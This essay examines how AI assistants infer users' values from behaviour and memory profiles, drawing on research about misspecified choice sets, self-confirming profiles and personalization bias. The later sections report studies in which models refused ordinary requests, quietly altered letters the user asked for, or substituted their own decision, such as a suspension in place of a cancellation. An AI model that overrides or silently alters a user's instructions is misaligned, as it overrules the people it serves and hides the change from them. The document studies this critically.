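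An assistant can also make the opposite error. Suppose a user asks for the next flight home at any price because a parent is in hospital. In the same example, 20% of thrifty people and 70% of others would not ask for the cheapest flight on an ordinary day. An assistant that doesn't know about the hospital would lower its estimate of the probability that the user is thrifty from 0.3 to 0.11. But almost anyone would take the next flight in such an emergency, so the estimate should barely move. In both cases, the assistant infers the user's values as if the request had been made on an ordinary day.

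One part of the situation is especially easy to get wrong, namely which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied robots that learn what people want by watching what they choose. In a standard model of choice, the probability that a person picks an option depends on everything else that was available:

P(choice | values, options) = exp(β × worth of the choice) / sum of exp(β × worth of each option)

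Here "worth" means how good an option is by the person's own values, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. A robot that adds up the wrong options gets the wrong probability. In the researchers' example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and never notices a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

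Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds, where a robot had to learn from one demonstration how much a person minded crossing lava. The median loss was zero, so the mistake often made no difference to how well the robot then acted. Some mistakes left the robot less certain than it should have been, which is fairly safe. But in the worst cases, it came to believe the opposite of what it should have. This happened when the person and the robot shared only some options and the best option was one the robot wrongly thought the person could have chosen.

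Even if an assistant knew the user's situation, it couldn't infer their values from behaviour alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that behaviour can't determine both what people value and how rationally they pursue it. A traveller who always books the cheapest seat could be thrifty and sensible, or could love comfort and choose badly every time, and neither explanation is much simpler than the other. The assistant therefore also needs an assumption about how people make decisions, which it can't derive from their behaviour.

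### How a profile confirms itself

An assistant also influences which options its user has. Suppose the assistant, which is 0.89 sure that the traveller is thrifty, starts to list only cheap flights. The traveller makes two more trips and picks a flight from the list each time. If the assistant gives these choices the same weight as the earlier requests, each one multiplies the odds of thrift by 2.67, and its confidence rises to about 0.98.

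Those two choices contain no information about thrift, because anyone who picks from a list of cheap flights picks a cheap flight. Each choice should leave the odds unchanged. Instead, the assistant has treated choices limited by its own list as evidence of the traveller's taste, and it is now even less likely to show more expensive flights.

In practice, a user can reject the list. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which models feedback loops in recommendation software, separates choices among recommended items from choices that people make independently among the items they know about. An assistant could draw the same distinction. Suppose that 5% of thrifty travellers and 25% of others would ask to see something more comfortable. (These figures are invented too.) Accepting the list is then weak evidence of thrift, while a request for a better seat is strong evidence against it:

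| What the traveller does | Odds multiplied by | Belief in thrift, starting from 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the list twice, and the assistant counts this like the earlier requests | 2.67 each time | 0.98 |
| Accepts the list twice, with no way to ask for anything else | 1 each time | 0.89 |
| Accepts the list twice, but could have asked for other flights | 1.27 each time | 0.93 |
| Asks once for a more comfortable flight | 0.2 | 0.62 |

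Even the lower figures are too high if the user made the three original requests because of an employer's cap. Careful counting keeps the belief from growing without cause, but it can't correct the original mistake.

A profile may also change the person it describes. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) draws on research into how people's interests and what they see online influence each other. Someone who keeps choosing the same kind of thing may have a lasting preference for it, may have been influenced by what they saw earlier, or both. The paper applies this to AI assistants, since a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. It also notes that such spirals don't always escalate. A traveller whose assistant shows them only cheap flights for years might grow used to them, or forget that a better seat costs only slightly more. The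 profile would then become more accurate, partly because the assistant had influenced the traveller.

The flight case is easy to fix. The memory system could store the list of flights with the user's choice, so that a later model can take the options into account. The assistant could also include a more comfortable flight in each list. A thrifty traveller would need only a second to skip it, and if the assistant is wrong about the traveller, their choice could reveal the mistake.

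### How a profile changes the reading of an event

A mistaken profile could also distort how a model understands the situation itself. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 language models a standard test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model must choose what he most likely feels. The expected answer is joy. The models answered either with no information about the user or with a user profile in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation.

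The researchers made two profiles of each of 30 characters, one with wealth, useful connections and other privileges, and one with few resources and many obstacles. The questions are about Kevin and other strangers, so the user's circumstances shouldn't affect the answer. The researchers also removed nine of the 42 questions because human judges thought people from different backgrounds might reasonably answer them differently.

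For 11 of the 15 models, adding a profile changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount, usually for the worse. Four models show the range of results:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

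With 33 questions left, each is worth about three percentage points. Claude got about four more questions wrong with a profile than without one, but the difference between advantaged and disadvantaged users was less than one question. Several of the stronger models did better with advantaged profiles, while Qwen2.5 did better with disadvantaged ones, so the direction of the bias varies by model.

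Some of the harm probably comes from adding text to the prompt, whatever it says, because any extra text may distract a model. When the researchers put an unrelated conversation before each question, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 69% to 44%, much further than it fell with a profile. But distraction alone doesn't explain why paired profiles gave different results, and Fang and colleagues found that the profiles' length, readability and emotional tone didn't explain it either. They attributed 71% of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes with disadvantaged profiles, and 93% of its mistakes with advantaged ones, to irrelevant details about the user entering its reasoning.

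In a smaller test with three models, adding a single fact about the user (income, education or disability) made no significant difference. The full profiles may have mattered because they gave a consistent picture of a person's life, or the smaller test may have missed a real effect of single facts.

The users in this experiment were fictional, so their profiles were neither right nor wrong, and no model had to infer anyone's values. The results matter for value inference because the formula needs an accurate account of the situation. Suppose a profile describes a user as thrifty, and the user mentions being nervous about a job offer. The assistant may assume the problem is the salary when the user is worried about moving away from friends. If it then saves "User worries about pay", the profile will contain new evidence that the user is thrifty, even though the user hasn't chosen anything.

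### When an assistant resists a change of mind

When people change their minds, an assistant's profile of them may conflict with what they ask for. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) uses the term "relational schema" for an assistant's overall picture of a user and of how it should help that user. Yang uses "relational schema lock-in" for cases where the assistant lets this picture override a current instruction without the user's authorization. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its supporting materials are under embargo, so other researchers can't yet check the individual judgments behind its figures.

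Yang first collected public accounts of such behaviour. Searches of Reddit, Hacker News and app reviews returned 7,786 candidates. Together with a smaller search of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, they produced 118 reports that met Yang's criteria. In one, a user asked for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the images the user had tried that day, pointed out that there had already been several "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused to help. This closely resembles correspondence bias, because an unsatisfactory picture is enough to explain why someone would ask for another. Another assistant refused a technical request by citing a user's earlier, unrelated remark about sleeping badly.

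Yang searched for complaints about assistants that resisted their users, so we can't tell from these reports how common the behaviour is. Some also have other explanations. Several came from users of companion apps whose characters begged them not to leave, and the companies that make these apps have a commercial reason to keep people talking.

The next study tested six models under controlled conditions. Each model held ten rounds of conversation with a simulated executive who had removed a senior technical employee, Alex, four months earlier. Depending on the version, the executive remained sure that the removal was right, wavered but kept returning to that view, or came to see it as a mistake. The executive then asked for a message that contradicted the conversation, either an offer to reinstate Alex or an announcement that the company would hire someone else.

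The models withheld the message in 73 of 270 runs. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without any earlier conversation, they delivered all 130 messages. (Yang no longer had access to Gemini by then.) Claude, Kimi and GLM accounted for 71 of the 73 refusals, but the other models sometimes altered the message instead:

| Model | Messages delivered | Delivered with changes the user hadn't requested |
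|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 |

Most of the changes softened the message and left the decision intact. DeepSeek, for example, added apologies or conciliatory language to nearly all of its offers to Alex. An offer to rehire someone might well include an apology anyway, so the earlier conversation may not explain all of these additions.

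Yang found more serious changes in a second scenario. A founder talked through plans to take a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses wrote the email as asked, while 45 withheld it and 36 wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead. GPT-5.4, used here in place of GPT-5.5, changed the decision in 13 of 15 runs.

The comparison without a history shows that the earlier conversation caused the refusals about Alex, but not that the models' picture of the user did. Ten rounds of discussion also gave the models facts about the company, arguments for one side and their own earlier advice, any of which could make a sudden reversal look unwise. The executive gave no reason for the change of mind, and Yang didn't test what would happen if the executive gave one.

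The wording of the refusals suggests what the models were relying on. Yang classed 49 of the 73 as soft refusals, in which the model asked for an explanation or urged the executive to reconsider before it would write the message. Of these, 44 cited the executive's own earlier statements or commitments. Only 11 generalized about the executive's patterns or tendencies, which is the kind of claim that is mistaken in an overgeneralized profile entry. (Some did both.) The study is therefore stronger evidence that a user's history can override an instruction than that a mistaken trait can.

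A model can also have an opinion about the user's history without acting on it. When the simulated executive asked whether there was anything else to consider, the models gave an opinion based on the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 did so every time, even though it had delivered every message.

All of this history came from a single long conversation. Yang considers it plausible that memory across conversations would have the same effect but didn't test it. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) offers some related evidence. In conversations of several turns, preferences and facts about a user continued to influence a model's behaviour after the researchers removed the prompt that established them.

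### Sending a letter that someone else changed

Yang's third study examined what people do when an assistant resists or alters their request. In it, 360 US adults managed a fictional $10,000 investment in a startup. They chose their reasons for supporting the startup and sent a letter urging others to invest. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. Every participant then chose to pull out completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter.

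Yang scripted the assistant's replies in advance. The assistant gave 60 participants the cancellation letter they had requested, and 53 of them (88%) sent it. It gave another 60 a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Of these, 45 (75%) sent the suspension letter, seven obtained and sent a proper cancellation, and eight sent nothing. Participants who received the altered letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than those whose assistant had written what they asked for.

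Some of the 45 may have read the letter and liked it. Yang asked them what they wanted only after they had sent it, and 34 said they wanted to suspend the investment while 11 said they still wanted to cancel it. Their answers therefore don't show what they had noticed or wanted when they sent it. Participants could send the letter, hold it or ask for changes, but they couldn't edit it themselves. Asking for a change in tone left the suspension in place.

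The assistant's replies were scripted, so the experiment can't show how often a real assistant would substitute a letter, or whether a mistaken profile would lead it to. It does show that a user's approval is a weak safeguard against such substitutions. When the assistant openly objected instead, 47% to 60% of participants sent a letter, and every letter they sent cancelled the investment as they had asked. Mentioning the participant's earlier reasons made no detectable difference compared with simply reopening the decision.

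### Past commitments and present instructions

An assistant that always obeyed the latest instruction could also act against a person's values. Someone who has resolved to stop gambling may later ask for the best odds on a football match. The resolution probably expresses this person's values better than the request does. For reasons like this, Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to be able to tell enduring values from fleeting preferences. They also want systems to distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation.

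Yang's experiment offers some support for this view. Among the 60 participants whose assistant obeyed at once, 53 sent a cancellation letter, but 26 later said they would rather suspend the investment. So at least 19 people sent a cancellation and then reported a different intention. People may be more careful with their own money than with a fictional investment, but they can clearly be less decided than their instructions suggest.

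Some users also ask an assistant to hold them to an earlier decision. One of Yang's public reports came from a programmer who wanted to learn how to structure a project and told the assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class, a self-contained unit of a program, the assistant refused because of that rule, and the programmer was delighted.

The programmer's assistant behaved much like the models that refused to write to Alex, but the programmer had authorized the refusal. The programmer's rule covered one project, had a purpose and anticipated the request that the assistant later refused. The assistant didn't have to infer a value from behaviour, because the programmer had already explained which wish should take priority. The executive had only given an opinion, that removing Alex was right, and people who state an opinion don't usually mean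 that others should stop them from changing it.

The case for honouring past commitments is therefore weakest where a profile rests on inference. The traveller who books cheap flights under an employer's price cap has never promised to be thrifty, so the assistant would have no commitment to enforce if it refused to book a comfortable seat for the traveller's honeymoon.

A rule can cause problems even if the user authorized it. If any later request can cancel the rule, it fails when the user needs it, but if nothing can cancel it, the user is bound by an old decision. Illingworth's own rule restricting a research tool to peer-reviewed papers outlived its purpose. A user could avoid both problems by deciding in advance how the rule ends, for example on a certain date or a day after asking to cancel it.

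When the user hasn't authorized anything, the assistant can ask. In one version of Yang's experiment, the assistant offered participants a choice between hearing its view and going straight to the letter, and 37 of 61 chose to hear it. Only 61% went on to send a letter, compared with 88% when the assistant simply obeyed. Yang concludes that assistants should save such questions for high-stakes decisions. If an assistant departs from an instruction in an important way, Yang recommends that it say so outside the document and get explicit approval.

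A memory system could store rules the user has authorized separately from its guesses about the user. The programmer's entry might read, "On this project, don't write complete classes for me, even if I ask, until I say I've finished learning the architecture." Unlike a guess such as "User is thrifty," this entry records the programmer's permission to refuse a later request and the limits of that permission.
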